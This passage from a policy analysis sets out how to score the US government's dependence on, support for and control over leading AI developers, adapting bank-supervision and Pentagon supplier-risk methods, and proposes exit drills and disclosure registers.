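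An exemption suggests that the state depends on a firm only if an agency needed the firm's product. If the developer asked for the exemption and no agency needed the product, the firm's influence is a more likely explanation. The lists of organisations that officials approved for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June would help distinguish the two, particularly if they showed which organisations were government suppliers.

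Hiring former officials may give an AI company influence, or only knowledge of how its customer works. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national-security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. The government also needs people with experience of building AI, and many of them have worked for a developer. Officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. If they later accept people with similar ties to Anthropic's rivals, hostility to Anthropic is a more likely explanation for his removal than fear of capture.

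A simple measure would be the share of senior officials in AI purchasing and testing who join a developer within two years of dealing with it. To tell whether those moves mattered, an analyst would have to compare the officials' decisions about that developer with their decisions about its rivals.

For each disputed contract clause, an analyst can compare the first draft, the signed text and any later amendments to see whose wording survived. The analyst should also record whether the agency had an approved replacement on the day it signed. Most of these texts are secret, and the public tends to hear only about disputes that end in a lawsuit or a leak, so quiet compromises by either side are likely to be missing from the count.

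## How can the signs be combined into one assessment?

An analyst should combine the signs into three separate scores, for dependence, support and control, and show where evidence is missing. By December 2026, there was enough public evidence to score the US government's control over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, and some evidence of its support for them. There was almost no public evidence that would settle whether the Pentagon depends on OpenAI, Google or SpaceX for AI.

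Bank supervisors and the Pentagon already have methods for scoring firms whose loss would do serious harm. These methods are useful models for assessing AI firms, but both would need changes.

### How supervisors score the most important banks

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out an international method for finding banks whose failure would damage the world economy. It measures how much harm a failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. Supervisors calculate the score in five steps:

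1. They collect 13 figures from each bank in a sample that includes the world's 75 largest.
2. They divide each figure by the total for the whole sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's payments gets 300 points for payments.
3. They average the figures within each of five categories, although two of the four substitutability figures count half as much as the others.
4. They cut any substitutability score above 500 to 500.
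5. They average the five categories, each of which counts for 20%. A bank that reaches 130 points is globally important and must hold extra capital to absorb losses.

An older edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* works through an invented bank.

| Category | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans and other exposures | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Money owed to and by the bank abroad | 63 |
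| Interconnectedness | Dealings with other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 208 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, and help with selling new shares and bonds | 837, cut to 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 392 |

The bank's final score is 283. Without the cap on substitutability, it would be 350, which would raise the bank's extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 2% under the thresholds in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The committee added the cap because substitutability was having a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, safekeeping and securities sales.

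The cap limits the score in one of the five categories to 500, which adds only 100 points to the average, so a bank that handled every payment in the world but was otherwise tiny would fall short of the 130-point threshold. Supervisors could still use their judgement to add it to the list, but under the rules they should do this only in rare cases. The method is therefore good at finding banks that are too big to fail but could miss a small, indispensable one.

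It also treats market share as a measure of how hard a bank is to replace. Two banks that each handle 10% of payments get the same points, even if one bank's customers could leave in a day and the other's would need a year. For an AI developer, the time customers would need to leave matters more than anything else in the score.

The committee's openness is more useful to copy, because anyone can check the result using the cut-off, sample totals and individual bank figures that the committee publishes. The November 2026 list has 29 banks, with JPMorgan at the top, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

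### How the Pentagon assesses its suppliers

The Pentagon's "fragility and criticality" assessment starts with a product rather than a firm. *Identifying and Mitigating Industrial Base Risk for the DoD* (Sleeper, Warner and Starns, 2014) describes how officials tested it in ten pilot projects in 2013. Assessors pair each capability, such as a component or a technology, with a company that supplies it. They then ask how hard the capability would be to replace (criticality) and how likely its supply is to be disrupted (fragility).

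After the pilots, the Pentagon settled on six criticality factors and four fragility factors. The table applies them to Claude's role in Maven, the military's targeting and battlefield system, before the February 2026 ban.

| Factor | Claude in Maven |
|---|---|
| **Criticality** | |
| Is the product made only for defence? | No. Businesses use Claude too. |
| Does it need specialised workers? | Yes, to connect a new model to Maven. |
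| Does it need defence-specific design knowledge? | More for Maven than for the model. |
| Does it need special facilities or equipment? | Yes, classified networks. |
| How long would it take to restore? | Months. |
| Are there good alternatives? | Rivals were "just behind", an official said. |
| **Fragility** | |
| Could the supplier go out of business? | Anthropic was losing money but could raise more. |
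| How much of its sales come from the Pentagon? | Less than 1% came from all government agencies. |
| How many firms are in the market? | At least five in the United States. |
| Does supply depend on foreign sources? | Yes. Taiwan makes most advanced chips. |

None of the four fragility factors would have predicted the customer's ban on the supplier. For AI, assessors should add the risk of a dispute over how the government may use the model.

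In the pilots, experts met in a workshop and gave each factor a score from 1 to 5. If they could not agree, they recorded the score that implied more risk. They averaged the scores and plotted each pair on a chart, with criticality on one axis and fragility on the other. Pairs that were high on both went forward for closer investigation.

Sleeper and colleagues found problems that would also arise with AI. The experts knew the products well but often knew little about the suppliers' finances, so some teams ignored several fragility factors. A fixed scale for delivery times also failed, because it rated a wait of over two years as a serious risk when some programmes routinely planned for three. The teams judged "reconstitution cost" by how long it would take to restore the capability, so the Pentagon renamed the factor "reconstitution time".

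In a follow-up paper, *Implementing Filters to Identify and Prioritize Industrial Base Risk*, Sleeper and Starns (2015) stress that the danger to the Pentagon is losing a capability rather than a particular vendor. This distinction is especially useful for assessing SpaceX, because the Pentagon may need its rockets badly and have little need for Grok. A single score for the whole company would hide that difference.

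The method is still in use. *Supply Chain Risk Management for Army Air to Ground Missile Acquisition Programs* (Hudgins, 2025) applied it to four suppliers of the Army's Hellfire missile and its successor. It found that the main contractors were critical but stable, and that the weakest points were specialised suppliers further down the chain. An AI assessment should therefore cover chips and cloud services as well as developers. Hudgins took her contract figures from USAspending.gov, which does not cover the four developers' 2025 agreements.

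A high score does not by itself justify a rescue. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Assessments* (2014) required officials to show, before they spent public money to preserve a supplier's capability, that it would be lost without help and that sustaining it was more efficient than rebuilding it later. They also had to consider alternatives, such as using a substitute, relaxing the requirement or stockpiling the product. With AI, the equivalent of a stockpile is a copy of the model that the government can run itself.

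### Indicators for reliance on outside AI

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests what to measure when the supplier is an AI company. The board coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, and its indicators concern banks and other financial firms. Most would work equally well for government agencies:

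- **Criticality:** a register of the AI services whose failure would seriously damage a firm's important operations.
- **Concentration:** the number of critical services that depend on one provider, or on providers with close ties to each other.
- **Substitutability:** the cost and time needed to switch, the price and performance of rival models, and the number of competing providers.
- **Systemic importance:** the number of major institutions that use outside AI for critical operations, and their share of the sector's assets.

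Regulators rarely measure substitutability well. The board surveyed its members, received 28 responses, and found little evidence that authorities were examining it in depth. In most surveys, firms report how many AI applications they use and how many come from outside the firm.

Such counts can exaggerate dependence. The board cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which outside companies supplied 33% of AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. But the firms rated only about 16% of those outside uses as highly important.

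The board also wants regulators to look at suppliers' own suppliers. A bank with two AI providers may still lose both at once if they use the same cloud company. The board notes that open-weight models can reduce this risk.

### A scorecard for AI developers

The scorecard below has three statements each for dependence, support and control, and each true statement scores one point. If evidence for some statements is missing, the score becomes a range, from the total if all of them are false to the total if all are true. The denominator shows the relative size of each finding, so a small subsidy doesn't look as important as a large one.

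| Score | Statement | Data source | Denominator | Possible updates | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Replacing the model would take longer than the agency can tolerate. | Tests and records of past moves | Longest tolerable gap | Yearly | A slow move proves that there was no substitute. |
| Dependence | Most of the agency's essential AI work runs on the developer's models. | Usage logs | All AI work on essential systems | Quarterly | A widely used model must be hard to replace. |
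| Dependence | Officials justified most purchases by finding no other source. | Published justifications | All money committed to the developer | After each award | Haste or secrecy means that no rival exists. |
| Support | The developer receives datacentre subsidies directly. | Tax agreements and state lists | Cost of the datacentre | Yearly | The developer keeps savings that really go to its landlord. |
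| Support | The federal government has lent it money, guaranteed its debt or bought its shares. | Company filings and federal budgets | All money the developer has raised | After each deal | The whole loan is a gift. |
| Support | Lenders charge it less because they expect a rescue. | Bond prices | Interest paid by a similar firm with no hope of rescue | Daily | Cheap borrowing must come from the state, even if the firm is very profitable. |
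| Control | Officials restricted one of its models in the past year. | Government orders and company statements | All its major releases | Yearly | A delay was voluntary because the company called it so. |
| Control | Officials test its models before release. | Testing agreements | All its new models | After each release | A right to test is a right to block. |
| Control | The government holds votes or a veto in the company. | Company filings | All votes, or all major decisions | After each deal | A larger stake always brings more influence. |

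The scorecard excludes contract values because an agency can rely heavily on a product it spends little on, as the Pentagon's use of Claude showed. Spending is still useful for calculating the share of purchases, by value, made without competition.

The next table shows the completed scorecard for the four developers. Its dependence scores cover the Pentagon excluding the National Security Agency (NSA), which needs a separate scorecard. "None known" counts as false because a federal shareholding or a restriction on a major model would probably have become public.

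| Statement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow to replace | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does most essential AI work | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bought as the only source | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Dependence** | **0–3** | **0** | **0–3** | **0–3** |
| Direct datacentre subsidies | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Federal loans, guarantees or shareholding | None known | None known | None known | None known |
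| Cheaper borrowing from expected rescue | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Support** | **0–2** | **0–2** | **1–2** | **0–2** |
| Model restricted in the past year | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government votes or veto | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| **Control** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Anthropic is the only developer with a definite dependence score, because it is the only one the Pentagon has tried to replace. Its score of zero is for December 2026 and relies on officials' statements that they have stopped using Claude. The score would have been higher in February. At the NSA, it might be between 1 and 3 even now, if the agency still uses Mythos and if the reports are right that it had no quick substitute.

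Google gets a point for subsidies because of its tax exemptions in Ohio. Anthropic and SpaceX may use Texas's exemption, but the state's list gives no amounts, and OpenAI's largest known benefit goes first to Oracle. The points for control reflect the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and the testing agreements that all four companies have signed.

Adding the three scores would be a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic would each total at least 2, but the two points Anthropic is certain to get come entirely from what officials did to it and agreed with it, and those points don't show whether anyone needs its models.

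### How far should one sign change a judgement?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is indispensable to the Pentagon, and then learns that officials bought its model without competition. If officials are three times as likely to do this with an indispensable developer as with a replaceable one, the probability that the developer is indispensable rises to 43%.

To see why, imagine 100 developers, of which 20 are indispensable. Officials buy without competition from 60% of the indispensable ones, which is 12, and from 20% of the other 80, which is 16. That makes 28 developers with the sign, and 12 of the 28 (43%) are indispensable. The same sum works with odds:

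new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the sign is if the developer is indispensable

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). So even a fairly strong sign leaves the developer more likely to be replaceable than not.

A weak sign should barely change the estimate. If an indispensable developer is 1.2 times as likely as a dispensable one to receive a tax exemption open to any large datacentre, the exemption raises the probability that a developer is indispensable from 20% to only 23%.

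The absence of a sign is also evidence. Of the 72 imagined developers that did not receive a no-bid contract, 8 are indispensable, so the absence of such a contract lowers the probability that a developer is indispensable to 11%. This inference works only if the analyst would have heard about such a contract, which is not the case for most intelligence contracts.

Choosing the multiplier is the hard part. Ideally, an analyst would compare how often the sign had appeared among suppliers that later proved hard to replace and those that proved easy, counting only suppliers that agencies tried to replace. There are too few AI cases for that, so it is safer to try several values. A multiplier of 2 gives 33% and a multiplier of 4 gives 50%. If a conclusion holds at one value but not the other, the evidence is too weak to support it.

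### Why several signs can be one piece of evidence

An analyst can easily count the same evidence more than once. The Pentagon's August 2026 memo on Palantir directed money to the company and told agencies to find uses for its software, so later increases in spending, purchases without competition and user numbers could all result from the memo. If the analyst treated these three signs as independent, and each were three times as likely for an indispensable company as for one that isn't, the odds that Palantir is indispensable would rise from 0.25 to 6.75, and the probability from 20% to 87%.

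But one memo could have caused all three signs. An analyst who already knows about the higher spending should expect the new users, whether or not Palantir is hard to replace. If the second and third signs are then only 1.2 and 1.1 times as likely for an indispensable company as for a replaceable one, the probability is about 50%. Even that is on the high side, since the memo mainly shows support.

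The same caution applies to the four developers' 2025 agreements. Because they followed a general policy and had the same ceiling, it is better to count them as one decision about AI than as four findings about individual firms.

The analyst can check which signs belong together by imagining that officials had never adopted the policy. Of the signs that would then be missing, the analyst should count only the strongest in full. A sign that would have appeared anyway, such as commanders continuing to use Claude in Iran after the president had banned it, deserves separate weight.

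### Weights, secrecy and the rewards of looking indispensable

Any set of weights is partly arbitrary. Giving all nine statements one point each is simple, but nobody has shown that they are equally informative. It is mildly reassuring that when Sleeper and colleagues tried different weights and fewer factors in the Pentagon's pilots, no high-risk item became low-risk or the reverse. But the same experts produced the scores and judged them to be right, so this is better evidence that the results were stable than that they were correct.

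An assessment of dependence should start with switching time. If an agency can replace a model as quickly as it needs to, the developer is not indispensable to that agency, however much work the model does or however officials bought it. The analyst should therefore count usage and purchasing method only if the agency can't switch in time. Averaging the three signs would let heavy use outweigh an easy replacement.

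Secrecy is harder to fix because it doesn't hide facts at random. The most sensitive systems are the most likely both to be classified and to be hard to do without. Even the Pentagon's 2014 rules for assessing suppliers left out products used only in classified programmes. A version of a model built solely for a secret network might fall outside similar rules. Showing a range avoids counting missing facts as zero, but the analyst still won't know where in the range the truth lies.

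Firms also have reasons to look indispensable, so they can help produce the signs that an analyst counts. Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue comes. The impression makes politicians nervous about withdrawing support and reassures investors and foreign governments that are considering large deals. Each deal creates another party that would lose if OpenAI failed and might lobby on its behalf.

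Observers can reinforce this by assuming that the government needs the firms it pays attention to. Zhang judged in an informal assessment that AI was still more "nice to have" than essential for most companies and consumers. But she took the Pentagon's partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as a sign that these firms were becoming essential to the state. Because the Pentagon had four suppliers, the agreements are weak evidence that it needed any one of them.

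Officials may also have reasons to overstate or understate how much the state depends on a firm. Those who want a bigger budget may call a system essential, and those who have just banned a supplier may call it easy to replace. The most credible statements go against the speaker's interest. For example, a Pentagon official called Anthropic's rivals "just behind" while the department was threatening to drop Anthropic, when the official had good reason to say they were just as capable.

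Banks have the opposite incentive, because those with higher scores must hold more capital. The Basel Committee intends this to discourage them from becoming more important. AI developers would have less to gain from exaggerating the government's dependence on them if a high dependence score also brought obligations. For example, the government could require a high-scoring developer to leave a working copy of its model with the agency and help a rival connect a replacement.

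### Does it take a real loss to reveal dependence?

These scores involve a good deal of guesswork, because it is hard to know what an agency needs until it loses it. Officials may not know which systems rely on a model until those systems stop, and seven months of replacing Claude revealed more about the Pentagon's dependence on it than any contract notice had.

But waiting until the state loses a firm's services is a poor way to find out whether it can do without them. The loss may come during a war, when the answer is least useful, and the result can still be ambiguous. The move away from Claude, for example, was gradual, so it does not show what a sudden loss would have done.

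Short outages also happen often. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that links ChatGPT outages to changes in the volume of share trading, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Agencies could study their own outages in the same way by comparing the work completed during an outage with that completed on similar days. But an outage of a few hours shows only the early harm and gives little evidence of how long a permanent replacement would take.

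An agency can learn more from an exit drill, in which it deliberately does without one developer for a limited time. A drill could work like this:

1. Before the drill, the agency writes down the longest interruption that each essential system can tolerate.
2. It cuts off the developer's models for part of the staff, or on a copy of the system if a live test would be dangerous.
3. Staff move the work to another model, to older software or to people.
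4. An outside auditor records how long this takes, how many errors follow, what it costs and which tasks nobody manages to do.
5. The agency repeats the drill each year, and at least once with every frontier model switched off.

Switching off every model would test whether the agency can do without the industry, but no government is known to have tried this. The drill should also cut off cloud services that the developer shares with its rivals, because a second model is no help if it fails at the same time.

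A drill would change an estimate much more than most public signs do. Suppose an agency would fail the drill 90% of the time if the developer were indispensable and 15% of the time if it were not. If the initial probability that the developer is indispensable were 20%, a failure would raise it to 60% and a pass would lower it to about 3%.

Agencies might prepare specially for a drill and so look less dependent than they usually are. If they prepare by getting a second model approved and training staff to use it, they will be less dependent afterwards. Preparation is a problem only if they assemble a temporary team that disbands after the drill, which is a reason to hold some drills without warning. Drills also can't measure the gradual harm of going without a developer's future models, so passing a drill should count for less when one company is well ahead of the others.

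Mandatory disclosure would make the results comparable. Each agency could keep a register of its essential systems, like those the Financial Stability Board suggests for critical AI services. For each system, the register would list the model's developer, the approved replacement, and how long switching took in the last drill. Developers could report their government revenue, including the sales through cloud companies and contractors such as Palantir that public contract databases often miss.

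Publishing the full register would show an enemy which systems to attack. Congress and government auditors could see the details, and the public could see totals: how many essential systems each agency has, how many rely on a single developer, and how many took longer to switch than the agency had said it could tolerate.
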